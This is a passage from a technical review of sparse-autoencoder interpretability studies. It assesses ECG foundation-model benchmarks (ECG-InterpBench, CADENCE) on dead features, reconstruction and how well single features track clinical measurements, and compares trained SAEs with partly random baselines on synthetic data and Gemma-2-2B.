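| 6,144 | 0.949 | 12.7% | 5,360 |
| 12,288 | 0.947 | 33.8% | 8,130 |
| 24,576 | 0.948 | 60.4% | 9,730 |

Doubling the width from 12,288 to 24,576 adds only about 1,600 working features. Dead features also weaken the claim of equal capacity, because two SAEs in the same block can have the same nominal width while the one with many more dead features has a smaller working dictionary. This probably matters little for the reconstruction ranking, since $R^2$ is so flat, but it could matter more for the share of clinical measurements that at least one feature tracks.

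Before looking at the test results, Duan and Qiu set a minimum standard for SAEs of an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 and fewer than 20% dead features. On average, the three narrower widths pass, and the two wider ones fail because they have too many dead features. Duan and Qiu keep the failing SAEs in the averages they use for the ranking, so that a model can't look good merely because its worst SAEs were excluded. As a result, the headline scores include many SAEs that fall below the benchmark's own standard.

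HuBERT-ECG has the best reconstruction and also the highest average share of dead features, 33.7%. ECG-FM has the lowest share, 13.7%. Duan and Qiu conclude that fidelity and use of the dictionary are distinct properties. The measurements are distinct, but they seem to be closely linked. When Duan and Qiu repeated the analysis on a second set of patients, ranking the six models by reconstruction gave the same order as ranking them by share of dead features, from HuBERT-ECG (reconstruction 0.990, 55% dead) down to ECG-FM (0.955, 10% dead).

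A similar pattern appears across layers in PTB-XL. The first layer has the best reconstruction (0.978) and the largest share of dead features (39%). Halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, reconstruction falls to about 0.937 and the share of dead features to about 16%.

HuBERT-ECG may have both the best reconstruction and many dead features because its representation is simpler than the other models', varying mainly along a few directions. A small number of features could then rebuild it, leaving the rest mostly unused. Duan and Qiu do not test this, but counting the directions that hold most of each model's variance would do much to settle it.

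Training also affects how many of an SAE's features are dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features when they took no precautions, but only 7% in their largest SAE when they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss. This loss trains dead features to rebuild what the rest of the SAE misses. Duan and Qiu describe no auxiliary loss in ECG-InterpBench, so better training might revive some of their dead features.

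An auxiliary loss might not revive most of the dead features. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a related project on CSFM alone, used one, but with an active budget of 128, 21% of its SAE features were still dead at a width of 8,192, 49% at 16,384 and 70% at 32,768. The dead share also grew with the active budget. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, BatchTopK SAEs instead had more dead features when the budget was very small (15), even with an auxiliary loss. Many of those features still fired occasionally, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

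A feature counted as dead may only be rare, and the difference matters in medicine. A feature that fires on one ECG in 5,000 has about an even chance of not firing on any of the 3,325 validation records. Gao and colleagues called a feature dead only if it hadn't fired in 10 million inputs. Rarity is unlikely to explain most of the dead features in ECG-InterpBench, since the second set of patients had several times as many held-out records and 64% of the features in its widest SAEs were dead. But some dead features may still be useful to a cardiologist looking for an unusual condition.

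### Why wider dictionaries do not help

In principle, a wider dictionary can do at least as well as a narrower one with the same budget, because it can contain the same features and leave the extra ones switched off. The drop in $R^2$ from 0.968 to 0.948 must therefore come from training, or from features that fit the training patients better than new ones.

Language-model researchers usually see improvement with wider sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is a fairly close comparison because it also uses one vector per item, in its case a scientific abstract. Its fitted curves show reconstruction error falling by roughly 8 to 11% with each doubling of width, and all its dead features had become active again by the end of training.

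The ECG result could come from a shortage of data. An ECG model produces many vectors for one trace, one for each short piece of signal, but Duan and Qiu report activations and active features per record. This implies that they reduce each trace to a single vector, though they do not say how. If so, an SAE learns from only 15,149 different vectors, fewer than the 24,576 features in the widest dictionary. Training runs for 8,000 steps of 256 records, so it uses each record about 135 times. By comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of almost the same widths on a billion inputs from GPT-2 Small, whose representations also have 768 coordinates.

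With more features than records, an SAE could memorise the training set by giving each patient its own feature. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every input perfectly with one active feature and reveal no structure. Memorising would not inflate the ECG scores, because they come from patients outside the SAE's training set. It also doesn't seem to be widespread. If the share of dead features is similar on the training set, a working feature in the widest SAEs fires on about 150 training records on average. Because this is an average, some features may still depend on a handful of patients.

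CADENCE provides a better test of the data shortage because Duan and colleagues trained its SAEs on about nine million vectors, each covering a tenth of a second in one lead. Increasing the width from 4,096 to 32,768 raised the share of variance explained only from 0.966 to 0.969. The number of features specific to a single diagnosis also stopped growing, with 459 at a width of 8,192 and 440 at 32,768. More data may therefore remove the slight decline, but it does not make wide dictionaries worthwhile. CADENCE covers one ECG model and comes from largely the same group, so a test by other researchers on other models would help.

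The loose budget is a more likely reason for the flat curve. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the budget approaches the number of coordinates, and that their scaling law holds only for small budgets. A budget of 96 is within the range that Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page gives as typical for language models, 20 to 200, but it is an eighth of the 768 coordinates here. Bussmann and colleagues used smaller budgets of 16, 32 and 64 for GPT-2 Small. With a budget of 96, the average feature in the narrowest dictionary fires on one trace in eight, which is too often for a detector of a rare condition.

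We can partly estimate how much this looseness contributes to the high $R^2$. If the 768 coordinates were independent, normally distributed noise and an SAE kept only the 96 largest positive values, $R^2$ would be about 0.36. The budget alone is therefore not enough to produce 0.968. The coordinates must be strongly correlated, so that a few features can account for many of them.

However, correlation does not require sparse concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the most variance and uses the same ones for every input. An SAE could exactly reproduce PCA with 96 directions by using 192 features, one each for the positive and negative sides of every direction. The ECG SAEs evidently do not do this, because nearly all 768 features in the narrowest dictionary are in use. But if 96 fixed directions rebuilt the representation almost as well as the SAEs do, a high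 $R^2$ would be weak evidence that the model stores separate sparse concepts. Duan and Qiu do not report that comparison, which would take little compute.

### Do different inputs explain the differences?

The six models receive the signal in different formats. ECG-JEPA takes eight leads and the others take twelve. Sampling rates also differ, and ST-MEM uses only the middle nine seconds of a ten-second recording. A difference between two representations might therefore come from the input format instead of what the models learned.

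Duan and Qiu address this with an audit that makes the models' inputs more alike. In one version, they start with eight independent leads and compute the other four for the models that need twelve. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. In another, they resample every ten-second trace to 2,500 points before fitting it to each model's input length. A third applies both changes. Each time, they use only training records to find the coordinate in the model's last layer that best tracks each of the 49 clinical measurements, then average the correlations in the test patients.

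Changing the leads made almost no difference, as expected, because four of the twelve contain no extra information. Changing the timing lowered the average correlation by 0.005 for ECG-FM, 0.006 for CARDIAC-FM and 0.013 for ST-MEM. The six models ranked in the same order in every version. Duan and Qiu conclude that the differences between models mainly reflect the representations themselves.

This is fairly convincing for the measure tested, because the largest change, 0.013, is small next to the gap of 0.146 between the best and worst models. However, the audit is a meaningful test for only three of the six models. The other three, CSFM, ECG-JEPA and HuBERT-ECG, already used 2,500 points, so their inputs barely changed. Each model also kept its own way of cutting a trace into pieces, which could affect the representation as much as the sampling rate does.

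The audit did not repeat the reconstruction test either, which matters for ST-MEM. Duan and Qiu compared each model's old and new representations with CKA, a similarity index that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, on which 1 means identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Five models scored at least 0.99, but ST-MEM scored 0.77. Its representation changed considerably when it received the whole recording, though its best coordinates followed the clinical measurements about as well as before. ST-MEM ranks last in reconstruction, and it might do better or worse with the full ten seconds.

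Duan and Qiu limit their claims to these six models, this set of clinical measurements and this family of SAEs, and they suggest trying other sparsity objectives and dictionary-learning methods. They say that the benchmark does not establish physiological mechanisms, clinical usefulness or patient outcomes, and they caution against reading its rankings as rankings of diagnostic performance. The rankings also differ between measures within the benchmark. HuBERT-ECG ranks first in reconstruction but fifth in how closely single features follow clinical measurements.

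## Whether single features follow clinical measurements in ECG models

An SAE can reconstruct a representation well even if a cardiologist would recognise none of its features. Duan and Qiu check for recognisable features using 49 measurements of the PTB-XL traces, including ventricular rate, QRS duration and the presence of a P wave, the small deflection before each normal heartbeat. Software computed these measurements, so the test compares features with a program's reading of the ECG rather than a cardiologist's.

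### How the test works

For each measurement $c$, Duan and Qiu compute its correlation $r_{jc}$ with every feature $j$ on 4,096 training records. They pick the feature with the largest absolute correlation, freeze that choice, and compute the correlation again on the test patients. A model's clinical accessibility is the average over all measurements:

$$j_c^* = \arg\max_j \, |r_{jc}^{\text{train}}|, \qquad \text{accessibility} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{c} \big|r_{j_c^* c}^{\text{test}}\big|$$

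A measurement counts as covered if its test correlation has an absolute value of at least 0.20. One feature may cover several measurements, so 40 covered measurements may involve fewer than 40 features.

Choosing the feature on the test patients would inflate its correlation through chance. A feature unrelated to heart rate still shows a small chance correlation with it, typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ records. With the 3,325 test records that is 0.017, but the best of 24,576 unrelated features would reach about 0.07. In a study of 200 patients, the best would reach about 0.30, enough for heart rate to count as covered. Wider dictionaries would also have an unfair advantage, because they offer more chances for a lucky match. Choosing the feature on the training records and then freezing the choice removes the problem, because chance correlations in those records do not carry over to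 new patients.

The threshold of 0.20 is low. The square of a feature's correlation with a measurement is the share of the measurement's variance that the feature accounts for, so a feature at the threshold accounts for 4%. The best model's average correlation is about 0.35, which corresponds to 12%.

Suppose heart rates in a group of patients have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute. Guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 beats per minute. Predicting from a feature that has a correlation of 0.20 with heart rate reduces that error to 14.7, and a correlation of 0.35 reduces it to 14.1. Duan and Qiu call 0.20 a descriptive cut-off and do not claim that it marks strong agreement.

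### ECG-JEPA has the most accessible features

The scores below average over widths, depths and seeds in the same way as the reconstruction scores.

| Model | Accessibility (95% interval) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.351 (0.343–0.359) | 77% |
| ECG-FM | 0.331 (0.322–0.340) | 79% |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.331 (0.322–0.339) | 81% |
| ST-MEM | 0.314 (0.304–0.325) | 73% |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.272 (0.258–0.285) | 66% |
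| CSFM | 0.266 (0.255–0.277) | 66% |

Thirteen of the 15 differences in accessibility between pairs of models remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. CARDIAC-FM has the highest coverage, although ECG-JEPA has the highest accessibility. This can happen because coverage does not depend on how far a correlation exceeds 0.20, so a model with many moderate matches can have higher coverage than one with fewer but stronger matches.

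The scores behind these averages vary widely between measurements. In ECG-JEPA, the median score is 0.406, and a quarter of the 49 measurements score 0.250 or less. Eight score at least 0.50, and four of those score at least 0.60. Ventricular rate, QRS duration, P-wave detection and the average time between beats are among the easiest to find. Ventricular rate and the time between beats measure nearly the same thing, since a faster heart has less time between beats.

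The SAEs were not trained on the test patients' ECGs, but two of the underlying models may have been. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) lists PTB-XL among the pretraining data of HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM, although their pretraining did not use these 49 measurements as labels. ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM were pretrained on other datasets. Any overlap with the test data evidently did not help HuBERT-ECG much, since it ranks fifth.

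### From a full readout to a single number

An accessibility of 0.35 could mean that the model barely encodes the measurements, or that it encodes them well but spreads them over many features. Duan and Qiu distinguish these possibilities with increasingly restricted readouts, all at a width of 6,144 features and averaged over the five depths.

The least restricted readout is a ridge regression on all 768 coordinates. Three other regressions use all the SAE's features, the 16 features that correlate best with the measurement in training records, and the best four. The last three readouts use only the best coordinate, the best SAE feature and the best random feature, respectively, also chosen on training records. The random features come from 20 dictionaries with random directions, which have the same width and limit on active features as the SAE and also remove negative values. Each table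 entry is a readout's absolute correlation with a measurement in test patients, averaged over the 49 measurements.

| Model | All coordinates | All features | 16 features | 4 features | Best coordinate | Best feature | Best random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.677 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.410 | 0.341 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
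| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.513 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.535 | 0.430 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.412 | 0.340 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.615 | 0.474 | 0.391 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

All six models encode the measurements fairly well. For ECG-JEPA, the regression on all coordinates reaches a correlation of 0.726, or about 53% of the variance, while the best single feature reaches 0.342, or 12%. Even the best single feature therefore misses most of what the model encodes about a typical measurement.

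In all six models, the best original coordinate follows the measurements more closely than the best SAE feature. The gap is between 0.035 (CSFM) and 0.079 (ECG-JEPA), and coordinates also have higher coverage (74 to 94%, against 65 to 80%). A researcher who wanted one number per measurement would do better to inspect the coordinates than the SAE features. A weighted sum of four SAE features follows the measurements more closely than the best coordinate, though only slightly in ECG-JEPA (0.430 against 0.421).

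In their discussion, Duan and Qiu emphasise a different comparison, in which SAE features beat random ones by 0.034 to 0.088. The random features have the same sparsity and the same number of candidates, so this gap does show that SAE training has an effect. But the random features already cover 48 to 70% of the measurements, so much of the coverage in the ranking requires no SAE training. In ECG-JEPA, SAE training raises coverage at this width from 70% to 76%, which is three more measurements out of 49, and in CARDIAC-FM it adds ten.

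ECG-JEPA also ranks first with random features (0.290) and with coordinates (0.421), so its lead owes little to its SAEs. The result suggests that a large part of its representation varies with the clinical measurements, so that many directions follow them.

Duan and Qiu write that the regression on all features retains 79.9 to 87.4% of the correlation that the regression on all coordinates achieves, but dividing one column of their table by the other gives 82 to 89%. They do not explain the difference, though they may have averaged the ratios over depths or measurements instead of taking the ratio of the averages. Some of the loss in correlation may come from overfitting, because the regression on features has eight times as many inputs (6,144 instead of 768) but uses the same penalty.

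The ranking of the models also depends on the layer. At the last layer, the average correlation of the best coordinates is 0.438 in ECG-JEPA, 0.332 in CSFM, 0.317 in ECG-FM and 0.292 in CARDIAC-FM. ECG-JEPA also leads on the average over depths, but there CSFM falls behind ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM. For someone who plans to use only a model's last layer, that layer's scores are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

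### Why a sparse feature can lose to a coordinate

Part of the gap may come from using correlation to score features that are usually zero. A coordinate has a value for every patient and can track heart rate over its whole range. When an SAE has 6,144 features and 96 are active per patient, the average feature is nonzero for only one patient in 64. It cannot distinguish a heart rate of 60 from one of 80 if it is zero at both.

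The cost is easy to calculate for a perfect detector. Suppose heart rate follows a bell curve and a feature switches on for exactly the fastest share $p$ of patients. Its correlation with heart rate is

$$r = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $t$ is the cut-off in standard deviations and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve there.

| Share of patients on which the detector fires | Correlation with heart rate |
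|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 8 (average at width 768) | 0.62 |
| 1 in 64 (average at width 6,144) | 0.32 |
| 1 in 256 (average at width 24,576) | 0.19 |

A feature that identified the fastest 1 in 64 hearts without error would score 0.32, close to the averages that Duan and Qiu find. At the greatest width, a perfect detector that fired at the average rate would score too low to count towards coverage. Some features must fire much more often than average, because a feature must be active in roughly a tenth of patients to score 0.60 on a bell-shaped measurement. Duan and Qiu do not report how often the chosen features fire, so it is unclear how much of the gap rare firing explains. One could find out by scoring the encoder's values before it removes the negative ones and applies the budget.

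An SAE may also divide one continuous quantity among several features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a toy example of points on a circle, where a single angle describes each point. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features all divide the circle into arcs, with one feature active on each. Using more features makes each one active less often and slightly lowers the training loss, so training favours the split.

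Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found something similar in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of SAE on one of its layers and examined how the features responded to quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week. Most of the SAEs learned some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. No small group of features represented a whole quantity. Bhalla and colleagues call this splitting "tiling" and argue that features should be interpreted in groups rather than one at a time.

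If an ECG model's SAE split heart rate across several features, each active in a different range, a single-feature test would miss most of the heart-rate information in the dictionary. For example, five features could each detect one fifth of patients, from the slowest hearts to the fastest. Even if every feature detected its group perfectly, the two outer features would correlate with heart rate at only 0.70 in absolute value, the next two at 0.27, and the middle one at zero. A weighted sum of the five would reach 0.95. The calibration table shows a similar pattern, with the score rising steeply as features are added, but noisy features would produce a similar table. Plotting each chosen feature's activation against its measurement would help distinguish these explanations.

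### The opposite result on one of the same models

SAE features do much better in CADENCE, the related project on CSFM. Duan and colleagues train an SAE with 8,192 features on CSFM's last layer, using 150,000 ECGs from the hospital collection MIMIC-IV-ECG. For each of 16 diagnoses, they find the feature that best separates patients with the diagnosis from patients without it. The best feature has an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best coordinate. In ECG-InterpBench, by contrast, CSFM's coordinates do better than its features.

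One obvious difference is the use of yes/no diagnoses, which suit sparse features. The detector for the fastest 1 in 64 hearts has a correlation of only 0.32 with heart rate, but an AUROC of 1 for whether heart rate is above the cut-off. Similarly, one CADENCE feature detects an abnormally slow heartbeat with an AUROC of 0.98. But diagnoses cannot be the whole explanation, because Duan and colleagues also tested their SAEs on continuous measurements. They applied the SAEs to PTB-XL without retraining and scored them on 49 measurements, apparently the same ones that ECG-InterpBench uses. The best feature beat the best coordinate in all five families of measurement at every layer. However, they used a rank correlation, which penalizes curved relationships less than the ordinary correlation in ECG-InterpBench.

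Duan and colleagues also chose the best feature and the best coordinate on the same test set that they used for the scores in their table of individual diagnoses. This favoured the SAE, which had 8,192 candidates while the original representation had 768, but the advantage is small with a test set of about 15,000 ECGs. For ST depression, which appears in only about 1.3% of the ECGs, the best of 8,192 features unrelated to the diagnosis would reach an AUROC of about 0.58 by chance, and the best of 768 unrelated coordinates would reach about 0.57. That bias of around 0.01 is too small to explain a gap of 0.10, and the bias is smaller still for more common diagnoses.

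The way each study summarises an ECG is a more likely explanation. ECG-InterpBench appears to give the SAE one vector per record, whereas CADENCE gives it 1,200, one for each tenth of a second in each of the 12 leads. CADENCE also allows 1 in 64 features to be active per vector (128 of 8,192), but each feature has 1,200 chances to activate, and its score for the record is its highest activation across all the vectors. A feature that is inactive on almost every vector can therefore still have a graded value for many patients, which removes much of the disadvantage that sparse features have in ECG-InterpBench.

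For its probes, CADENCE instead averages the coordinates over all 1,200 vectors, and it seems to do the same when it compares single coordinates. Averaging dilutes any signal that is brief or confined to a few leads. The gaps for individual diagnoses at the last layer mostly fit this explanation.

| Diagnosis | Best feature (AUROC) | Best coordinate (AUROC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial flutter | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.020 |
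| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.027 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.044 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.099 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.969 | 0.797 | 0.172 |
| Inferior infarct | 0.830 | 0.642 | 0.188 |
| Left-axis deviation | 0.922 | 0.730 | 0.192 |

The first three are rhythm disturbances that usually last through the whole recording and affect many leads, and the coordinates trail only slightly on them. Premature beats are brief. The last three appear in particular leads or as differences between leads, and the coordinates trail by much more. ST depression fits this pattern less well, because it also tends to affect particular leads but its gap is only 0.032.

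In CADENCE, a probe on all the SAE's features predicts the diagnoses slightly better than a probe on all the coordinates (0.946 against 0.929), while in ECG-InterpBench, a probe on all the features loses 11 to 18% of the correlation. An SAE computes its features from the representation, so it cannot add information about the patient. The gain in CADENCE most likely comes from using each feature's highest activation, which preserves local detail that averaging destroys, although an SAE can also turn nonlinear relationships into ones that a linear probe can use.

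The comparison between features and coordinates also depends on layer depth. Duan and colleagues state that features beat coordinates on diagnoses at every layer, but their table gives first-layer averages of 0.726 for features and 0.736 for coordinates, with each doing better on eight of the 16 diagnoses. By the last layer, features do better on all 16. ECG-InterpBench averages over depths, including the first layer, whereas CADENCE's main result comes from the last layer.

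These results don't show whether SAEs isolate clinical concepts better than coordinates do. A fair test would take the highest and lowest value of each coordinate over the same 1,200 vectors, choose the best of these on training patients, and compare it with the best SAE feature. Until someone runs that test, the advantage in CADENCE could come from the SAE or from the way the vectors are summarised. The ranking of models is uncertain for the same reason. CSFM comes last in ECG-InterpBench, but its features look excellent when the SAE works on short pieces of the trace, and the same change might improve the other five models by more or less.

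### Do better readouts go with better features?

The calibration table provides a partial test of the idea that the information a predictor can extract from a representation is weak evidence of how that representation is organised. The table below ranks the six models by regression on all coordinates, by the best single feature and by reconstruction.

| Model | Rank by full linear readout | Rank by best single feature | Rank by reconstruction |
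|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| ECG-JEPA | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ST-MEM | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| CSFM | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The first two rankings are at a width of 6,144, where CSFM is ahead of HuBERT-ECG by 0.001 on single features. The rank correlation between the full readout and the best single feature is about 0.77, or 0.83 with the accessibility scores averaged over all widths. The rank correlation between the full readout and reconstruction is about −0.37. With only six models, a rank correlation needs to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures provide only weak evidence that the full readout is positively related to the best single feature, and no evidence that it is related to reconstruction.

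Models from which a linear predictor recovers more about the measurements also tend to have single features that follow them more closely, so predictive performance and interpretability are not entirely unrelated. This is expected, because a feature cannot follow a measurement that the model does not encode. The two rankings differ for ECG-JEPA, which is third on the full readout but first on single features. It encodes slightly less about the measurements than ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM do, but in a more concentrated form. HuBERT-ECG is the easiest to rebuild but among the worst on both the full readout and single features.

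Recovering QRS duration is also different from diagnosing disease. Duan and Qiu report no diagnostic accuracy for the six models, so their benchmark does not measure the gap between accuracy and interpretability that motivates it. Evidence about accuracy from other sources covers only some of the models.

Al-Masud and colleagues tested eight ECG foundation models, including four of the six in ECG-InterpBench, on 26 tasks and compared them with S4, a small model trained from scratch on each task. After fine-tuning, ECG-JEPA was among the three best models at interpreting adult ECGs, and ECG-FM came fourth. ST-MEM and HuBERT-ECG generally failed to beat S4. The accessibility ranking of these four models is similar, with ECG-JEPA first, ECG-FM second and the other two behind them. Two such rankings would agree this closely by chance about one time in twelve.

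*BenchECG and xECG* (2025) uses linear probes to compare two of the models on PTB-XL diagnoses. ECG-JEPA reached an AUROC of 0.902 and ST-MEM reached 0.867, so their ranking again matches their ranking by accessibility.

However, the agreement depends on the task. Al-Masud and colleagues also predicted patient characteristics, including age, laboratory values and measurements of the ECG itself. On these tasks, ECG-JEPA typically scored below S4, while ECG-FM matched S4 or scored slightly below it. This ranking is closer to that of the full linear readout, where ECG-FM also beats ECG-JEPA, than to the ranking by single features.

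Al-Masud and colleagues also found that models with similar performance had quite different internal structures. ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC, a much smaller model that they built, both did well on adult ECGs. Ten successive layers of ECG-JEPA had nearly identical representations, whereas ECG-CPC's representations changed steadily with depth. This supports the claim that accuracy does not determine how a model organises its representations, but only for how they change across layers. The similarity measure, a version of CKA, ignores rotation and so cannot show whether either model keeps clinical measurements in single coordinates or features. Adding ECG-CPC to ECG-InterpBench would help test this, because its accuracy on adult ECGs is close to ECG-JEPA's and any large difference in how accessible the measurements are would be hard to attribute to accuracy.

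## Testing sparse autoencoders against random features

In ECG-InterpBench, random features cover about half or more of the clinical measurements. A good score is therefore weak evidence of what an SAE has learned unless random features score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison for the scores that researchers usually report for language-model SAEs. They also trained SAEs on artificial data whose correct features they knew.

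### Recovering known features

The artificial data were vectors with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active in each vector. Korznikov and colleagues gave every SAE 3,200 features and a budget of 20 active features, so a wrong width or budget could not explain a failure. They then compared each true feature with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They looked for values above 0.8.

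In one version of the data, each feature was active in 1 in 160 vectors. In the other, the frequency varied by feature, from about 1 in 16 vectors to 1 in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real models.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | almost none | 7–9% |
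| Matryoshka (nests small dictionaries in larger ones) | almost none | 7–9% |

This was not visible in the reconstruction scores. With equal frequencies, the three failing types still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, although TopK had found about five times as many true features as the others.

A rough calculation shows how wrong directions can rebuild so much. Suppose an SAE has 3,200 completely random directions and uses the 20 that best match a given vector. In 100 dimensions, those 20 have an average cosine of about 0.28 with the vector. When the SAE adds them up, the parts that point towards the vector accumulate, while the other parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel:

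$$R^2 \approx \frac{(20 \times 0.28)^2}{(20 \times 0.28)^2 + 20\,(1 - 0.28^2)} = \frac{31.4}{31.4 + 18.4} \approx 0.63$$

The three failing SAEs reached 0.67 with equal frequencies, so they did barely better than random directions would.

When some features were more common than others, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. If they had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, BatchTopK's 8% would include only features active in more than about 1 in 35 vectors, and TopK's 43% would include those active in more than about 1 in 1,100. ST depression appears in about 1 in 77 ECGs in CADENCE, so a BatchTopK dictionary could miss it if ECG features behaved like these artificial ones.

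ECG-InterpBench uses BatchTopK, while an SAE study of EEG models that Duan and Qiu cite uses TopK, so the artificial data raise more doubt about the ECG dictionaries than about the EEG ones. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. With a budget of 20, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK.

Partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with fully trained ones on a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artefact of artificial data. But they also argue that the scores they used on the real model cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, this result does not show that the advantage is an artefact. Comparing TopK and BatchTopK on the same ECG representations would be more informative.

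The artificial test is also hard because its 20 active features share only 100 dimensions and interfere with each other. If all active features have a strength of 1, a simple encoder that measures each feature along its own direction will also measure a strength above 1 for about 40 inactive features. The main ECG experiment has an average of 96 active features in 768 dimensions, so interference there should be somewhat weaker. We do not know how many features an ECG model really has or how common they are, so the 7–9% is not an estimate for ECG models.

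### Three partly random baselines

No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions in which they restricted part of the training.

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding when features fire. It learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
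- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mainly using one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The SAEs had 73,728 features, and the results below use BatchTopK with an average of 160 features active per token.

Sparse probing tests how accurately a classifier can identify a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession, from one or five features. Causal editing tests whether changing feature activations can alter one fact without affecting others. For example, a successful edit would change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

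| SAE | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also tested automated interpretability on 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A language model described each feature based on texts that strongly activated it. Another model used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of them did. Fully trained features scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

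The paper's main claim is that its baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and choosing the best baseline for each score makes random features look stronger than any one baseline is.

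The probing and editing scores are best measured from a baseline of about 0.50. Guessing gives 0.50 on probing, so the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.50. Measured from there, the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement, and the soft-frozen decoder achieves all of it. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so similar scores there mostly mean that no SAE edited facts well.

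### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much these scores vary when researchers rescore the same SAE with a different seed. He used the same layer of the same language model. For probing with one feature, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is below that threshold, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise. For automated interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is probably real but small.

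The evidence for a match is much weaker with five features. The threshold falls to 0.012, while the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by 0.052 and the soft-frozen decoder by 0.126. Korznikov and colleagues call the gaps between the trained SAE and the best baseline modest. They did not test these scores for significance, but the lead over the soft-frozen decoder is more than five standard errors, based on the spread across their seeds.

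Across all their models and layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing with one feature and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Tests with only three seeds often miss real differences, so the 19 non-significant results do not show that performance was equal.

Chanin also tested probing on artificial data with known features. Scores tended to be higher for SAEs that recovered the true features more accurately. But with 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe's target was a single feature that the SAE was wide enough to learn, even though the SAEs' average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a poor dictionary, but it is less able to distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one.

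### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The limit of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it appears to. Let $s$ be a direction's random start and $t$ a feature that the SAE would benefit from learning, both with length 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's representation, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so $s \cdot t \approx 0$. Training can move the direction to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,t$$

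This new direction has length 1, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, so the rule allows it, and its cosine with the target is

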